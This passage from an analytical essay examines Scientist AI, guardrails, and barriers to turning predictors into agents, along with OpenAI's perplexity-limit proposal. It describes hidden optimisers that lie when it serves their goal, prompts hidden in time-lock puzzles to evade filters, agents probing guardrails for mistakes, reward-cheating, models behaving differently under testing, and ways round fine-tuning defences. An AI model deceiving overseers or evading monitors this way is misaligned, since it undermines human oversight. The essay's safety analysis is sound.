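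These tiny numbers depend on the errors being independent. The theorem does not assume this, and Bengio and colleagues use it only to give a sense of scale. A single fault, such as underrating harm whenever a user seems trusting, could cause all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a million had that fault, R would be at least about one in a million. Cohen and colleagues' theorem about imitating trusted people suggests a similar correction, because a program with a harmful exception that takes 100 extra bits to describe still has about 10^−30 times the weight of the honest program, and 10^−30 is far larger than 10^−20,000.

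Instead of assuming independence, an appendix treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with roughly one dimension per question. If there are a million dimensions, the harm depends on 10,000 of them, and the direction is random, then on average 1% of the squared error falls on those 10,000. The appendix's formula puts the chance of 2% or more falling there at under 10^−850. A real network's errors won't be spread so evenly. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if harmful errors lie in directions where the loss hardly changes.

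The argument about C relies on consequence-invariance. Programs learn to win at Go despite those odds because training rewards winning, and Scientist AI's training would include no comparable reward for harm. That training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident, if they shared some feature that it does reward.

| Claim | Status | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact posterior treats symmetrical futures alike | Proved | No test needed |
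| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C × R | Proved, for any C that meets the definition | No test needed |
| R is small | Assumed | Search for dangerous predictors among those with similar loss |
| C is small | Assumed | Check whether gradients and other quantities used in training reveal which predictors are dangerous |
| Factual statements keep their intended meaning | Assumed | Compare answers across paraphrases, translations and contradictions |
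| The guardrail would keep total risk within the limit if it used the exact posterior | Assumed | Check it for each harm and each kind of use |

Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute the claim that R is small, but a failed search would not confirm it. The most important bands are the hardest to sample because they contain accurate predictors, which random weights almost never produce. When asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio mentioned the risk that the meanings of statements drift during training.

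The assumption about the guardrail is also strong, because small risks can add up. If each of 1,000 answers adds 0.01 to the log-odds of harm, and these increases add together, the odds become about 22,000 times as high. If the assumption holds, a predictor that fully reaches the posterior is safe whatever R and C are. The bound is needed for the imperfect predictors that come before it.

### Hidden optimisers

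Training for accurate predictions might still produce a network containing an optimiser with its own goal, which answers accurately until lying would serve that goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that such lying would still require a coordinated pattern of errors, and that the bound covers such patterns whatever their cause. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes long schemes harder. The statements in any explanation the system gives must be consistent with the probabilities the network assigns elsewhere.

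This is a reasonable answer if R is small for such networks. But a hidden optimiser is a single cause that could make thousands of errors occur together, and the independence estimate fails in that case. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that accuracy and safety don't conflict, because the objective penalises the miscalibration that deception requires. The penalty could be very weak, though. The design requires training to give some minimum weight to questions about harm. If that weight is 1% and the network lies on one in a million of those questions, the lies affect only a hundred-millionth of the total training weight.

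Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it internally represents. Using one language for facts and claims should help, but a network may represent things it cannot express in words.

### The limits of filtering

The guardrail also faces an objection from cryptography. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably detect harmful prompts. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that is quick to seal but takes a long computation to open. An attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle and disguises it as an ordinary prompt. The filter misses the request because it doesn't have enough time to open the puzzle, while the model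 does.

If the attacker shares a secret key with the model or uses the model's public key, giving the filter more time doesn't help, as long as its running time stays polynomial. Another theorem shows that a model can produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. All of these results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions.

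Ball and colleagues apply their theorems to the 2025 version of Scientist AI and conclude that it could not reliably block all harmful prompts to a more powerful agent. The 2025 proposal had acknowledged that the guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees, but Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would use the untrusted system at all in that case. The 2026 paper doesn't discuss their result and leaves adversarial queries outside its scope.

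A partial answer is that checking an idea can be easier than producing it. Fornasiere and colleagues compare their design to proof systems in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful, untrusted prover. But such a verifier needs a proof whose steps it can check, and an agent's plan rarely comes with a proof that it is harmless.

The theorems show that there are models no such filter can make safe. They don't show that ordinary models are like this, and Ball and colleagues admit that their examples are contrived. The results matter most when a guardrail oversees an agent that is trying to get around it. A predictor without goals would have no reason to disguise its answers, so the theorems are a smaller problem when it screens its own answers, provided that training really has produced such a predictor.

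### Using the predictor in an agent

The safety bound covers only the predictor. Bengio and colleagues state that it does not prevent anyone from using the predictor as part of an agent, and that it does not cover the safety of such an agent. The bound also excludes deliberate misuse, uncoordinated honest mistakes and systems in which several predictors interact.

These exclusions are large because an honest predictor is very useful for building agents. A plan selector, for example, chooses better when its forecasts are more accurate. Bengio and colleagues also argue that anyone could in principle recover ordinary next-word probabilities from Scientist AI by asking, for each possible next word, how likely the text is to continue with that word. Someone who could ask such questions freely would have the equivalent of a base model, and could use it to act out a character with a goal.

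Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore restrict access. The public could ask only factual questions, and none about how agents would behave. Another copy of the system would block questions with dangerous answers. These measures work only if outsiders cannot use the predictor without them.

LawZero intends to use Scientist AI as a guardrail around agents. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that Scientist AI will first be used to block harmful actions by systems such as Claude and Gemini. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes a similar immediate goal and mentions the AI company Cohere as a possible partner. An agent that tries many actions until one passes would tend to find the guardrail's mistakes, much as a plan selector finds a predictor's overestimates. Bengio has said that developers will also have to design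 the agents so that they don't exploit the guardrail.

There are no prototype results to assess yet. The 2026 paper reports no experiments, and none of the three papers listed on LawZero's research page in late November tested a version of Scientist AI. One tested whether existing language models could detect disturbances to their own internal activity. According to Be Giant, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, the same year that Lifland and colleagues expect an AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers.

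Bengio and colleagues want to train the predictor from scratch, using only rewritten data, so building the full design may take longer than adapting an existing model. They suggest that experiments could start with a pretrained language model and continue training it with the new objective. This would test the method sooner, but the model would already have learned to imitate people, so a good result would be weaker evidence about a predictor trained only on rewritten data.

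## Can others be kept from turning a predictor into an agent?

A developer can keep outsiders from turning its predictor into an agent by keeping the weights secret and controlling every use of the model, but only until somebody else builds or steals an equally good one. Once the weights are public, no known technique reliably stops a determined group from training them into an agent. Agreements between developers could do more, but the limit OpenAI proposed in November 2026 is based on how well a model predicts text, and developers can build much better agents without improving the predictor.

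Hubinger and colleagues thought a careful leading developer could probably get its rivals to build predictors too, because a group that is behind has little reason to spend heavily on an untested alternative to a method that works. But the leader has no such influence over how rivals use their predictors, since trying a different use costs far less than training a new model. Hubinger and colleagues considered this one of the biggest problems with relying on predictors. The leader would have to use its model quickly to make the world safer, for example by producing alignment research or persuading other developers to slow down.

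### Secret weights and monitored access

Outsiders can't run RL on a model without its weights or the developer's help, so keeping the weights secret is a strong barrier while it lasts. But a strong predictor is a tempting target for theft, and Hubinger and colleagues mention governments and terrorists who might want one to design weapons. They also want developers to be careful about revealing what their models can do, because other groups are more likely to achieve an ability once they know it's possible.

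That kind of secrecy makes agreements harder to reach. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published measurements of how well OpenAI's models predict text. He acknowledged that the measurements give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

A developer can also keep the weights and let customers send prompts through an interface, which allows it to block dangerous requests and cut off customers who misuse the model. A scaffold is fairly easy to recognise from its prompts, since each one repeats the last with a new command and its result, but developers now sell their models for this use. A plan selector would be harder to spot, because its prompts are separate forecasting questions, such as how sales would respond to a price cut, and the customer's own code chooses among the answers. Restricting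 the public to factual questions, as proposed for Scientist AI, might not prevent this. Customers can also train another model on the answers, as Microsoft did when it trained Phi on reasoning by OpenAI's o3-mini.

### Screening what customers train on

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on the company's machines. According to *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock service had systems to prevent harmful fine-tuning, while Google's Vertex AI did not. Such systems can catch a customer who submits harmful examples, but they do little to stop someone from turning a predictor into an agent, because records of an agent doing harmless work are enough to train one. Hahm and colleagues showed that training on such records can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

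RL is harder to screen because the customer doesn't submit any example answers. The customer supplies tasks, the provider's model attempts them, and the customer's program (the reward function) sends back a score for each attempt. The provider sees the scores but not the program. *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) showed on a commercial service that a customer who rewards harmful answers can undo a model's safety training for as little as $20.

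Their defence tests the reward function with answers that the provider already knows to be harmful. The provider first trains a separate model to write such answers, which serve as bait. The defence then works as follows:

1. The main model writes a group of answers to a task, 24 in the experiments.
2. The provider replaces some of them, by default 6, with bait and doesn't tell the customer which.
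3. The customer's program scores the whole group.
4. The provider subtracts the average score of the model's own answers from the average score of the bait. The result is the reward divergence, δ.
5. If δ is zero or more, the provider reverses the sign of every reward, so that training pushes the model away from what the customer rewarded. If δ is negative, the rewards stay as they are. The model never trains on the bait itself.

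If the bait averages 8 points and the model's own answers average 1, δ is 7 and the provider reverses the rewards. False alarms are common at the start of harmless training, when nearly every answer scores zero and so δ is zero. In one experiment, the defence at first flagged up to 75% of harmless groups, but this did little damage because a reward of zero is still zero when reversed.

Huang and colleagues tested Bait on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They mixed harmful requests into three kinds of harmless agent training: a number game, household chores in ALFWorld and shopping in WebShop. Another model then rated how harmful the trained models' answers were. The average rating was 49.7 without Bait and 14.5 with it, while the success rate on the harmless tasks was 68.0% without Bait and 68.6% with it. Protection was weaker in the shopping experiment, where the rating with Bait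 was 22 and varied a lot between runs. In a timing test, Bait made training take 4% longer and use 47% more memory.

A customer who knows about Bait can try to disguise what the program rewards. One such strategy raised the share of harmful groups that escaped detection from about 5% to 30%. It also corrupted the customer's own training signal, and the trained model was no more harmful than before. But when the provider used only one bait answer per group, the same strategy roughly doubled the harm rating, from 6.1 to 13.7. Huang and colleagues left other strategies for future work. They also proved that the probability of missing a harmful group, when the customer doesn't disguise the rewards, is at most

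$$2\exp\left(-\frac{\min(\varepsilon,\,G-\varepsilon)\,\beta^2}{2C^2}\right)$$

where ε is the number of bait answers, G the size of the group, β the expected value of δ and C the highest possible reward. With 6 bait answers out of 24, a highest reward of 10 and an expected δ of 7, this comes to 46%. The guarantee is thus much weaker than the measured result, a miss rate below 10%.

Bait protects a model's refusals and deliberately allows harmless agent training, so it doesn't prevent people from turning a predictor into an agent. A base model also has few refusals to protect. To prevent the conversion, a provider would have to reject every reward that depends on results, which would mean not offering RL on that model.

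### Weights that resist further training

Nobody can screen what people do with weights they have downloaded, so some researchers try to make the weights resist harmful training. One approach is to simulate the attack during training. The developer repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for a fixed number of steps, then adjusts the original so that such fine-tuning works less well. An attacker who trains for more steps, or in a different way, may still succeed.

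*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tries to improve this approach by scaling up the simulated attacks. But *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences against malicious fine-tuning erode as training continues, and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simple attacks can get past them.

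A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered text about dangerous biology out of the pretraining data. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than earlier studies of comparable attacks had tested. But the models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt, so a scaffold with a search tool could supply some of what the filter removed.

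Filtering training data would be much less effective against agency than against a narrow subject in biology. Most writing about people describes them pursuing goals, and a model trained without such writing would be a poor predictor. Leaving out records of AI agents at work would probably make conversion harder, but anyone with the weights could train the model on such records later.

The best result also covers less training than a serious conversion can involve. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million answers. Even at 1,000 tokens each, that is 5.3 billion tokens, about 18 times as many as in the *Deep Ignorance* test. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of training differ. Resistance to training also doesn't stop anyone from putting a scaffold around the weights as they are.

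### A common limit on prediction

Technical barriers aren't enough on their own, so some developers have proposed rules. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each successive limit. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that the essay names no outside verifier. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as no limits at all.

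The suggested yardstick comes from Pachocki, who argues that most techniques in modern AI "harness" intelligence that comes from training a predictor, so developers should track progress in prediction. His measure, perplexity, is the exponential of the average next-word loss, so lower is better. OpenAI measures it on its own private code. According to The Rupture Brief, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a probability of about 37% (as a geometric mean), and the later models gave it about 47%. Pachocki expects further major new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50%. Developers would have to reach a milestone before crossing a first limit, and his example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning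 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

Such a limit could soon have a real effect. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 per year after that. A fall of 0.06 would have taken nearly three years at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one.

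### Why the limit leaves conversion open

Perplexity measures the model before any RL, so a developer could stay within the limit and still turn its predictor into a much stronger agent. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar perplexity, though a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens makes the comparison less certain. Apart from GPT-4.5, which was a larger model, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's perplexity might therefore have allowed most of that progress.

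In his reply for Anthropic, Kaplan compared OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's index of overall ability. The table combines figures from the reply as reported by The Rupture Brief, Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), and the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

| Model | Loss before RL | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
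| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 |

OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o, which explains why the three models' losses hardly differ. The 22-point gap in scores between GPT-4o and o3 came from what OpenAI did to the same predictor afterwards. GPT-4.5 was a better predictor than GPT-4o but scored only 10 points higher, so a limit set between the losses of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

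Kaplan worries about pushing developers towards RL partly because he thinks it "may be a more dangerous path". Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. His concern fits the experiments in which rewards that were easy to cheat made models misbehave elsewhere.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think later training alone may be enough to turn an existing predictor into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build even smarter AI despite the limit on pretraining perplexity. They support the proposal anyway, because it would slow progress somewhat and create a standard that developers could extend to later training. They would like it much more if it also restricted the discovery of better pretraining methods. Otherwise developers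 would accumulate unused methods, and a company that broke the agreement, or someone who stole the methods, could use them to quickly make the progress that the limit had prevented.

Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. For example, a passage with a total loss of 100 has a loss per token of 1.0 if it is divided into 100 tokens, but 0.77 if it is divided into 130. According to Davidmanheim, OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is not hard. Each company tests on its own code, though Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily make a shared test.

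Cheating is a harder problem. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Subtler tricks would be harder to detect, so auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little more to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

### What a rule on agents would have to measure

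The obvious thing to limit is the computing power used for RL. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already proposes that developers publish how they allocate their computing power, along with how much AI research AI does by itself and how well people oversee agents. A limit on RL computing would restrain the agents that need the most of it, but first turning a predictor into an agent takes so little that it could easily stay below the limit.

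Such a limit would also encourage developers to get the same result in other ways, such as using ordinary next-word prediction to train a model on another agent's most successful runs. This method selects outputs by their results, much as RL does, so a rule would have to cover how developers choose their training data, including any agent records they add during pretraining.

A rule could instead require tests of the finished system, however it was made. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan wants developers to track models' overall ability after all training, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. The results would depend on the scaffold, the tools and how long the model is allowed to reason, so testers would have to use the strongest setup available and repeat the tests when somebody found a better one. They would also have to account for models that behave differently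 because they recognise that they are being tested.

Tests of a model's abilities don't show whether its training rewarded cheating. To find that out, inspectors would need to examine the reward functions and a sample of the high-scoring runs, which requires access inside the company. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

One commenter on Davidmanheim's post preferred a cap on computing power to any limit on what models can do. A cap on total computing power would cover both pretraining and RL, so regulators wouldn't have to decide where prediction ends and agent training begins. But the cap would have to be very low to prevent small groups from converting predictors whose weights are already public.
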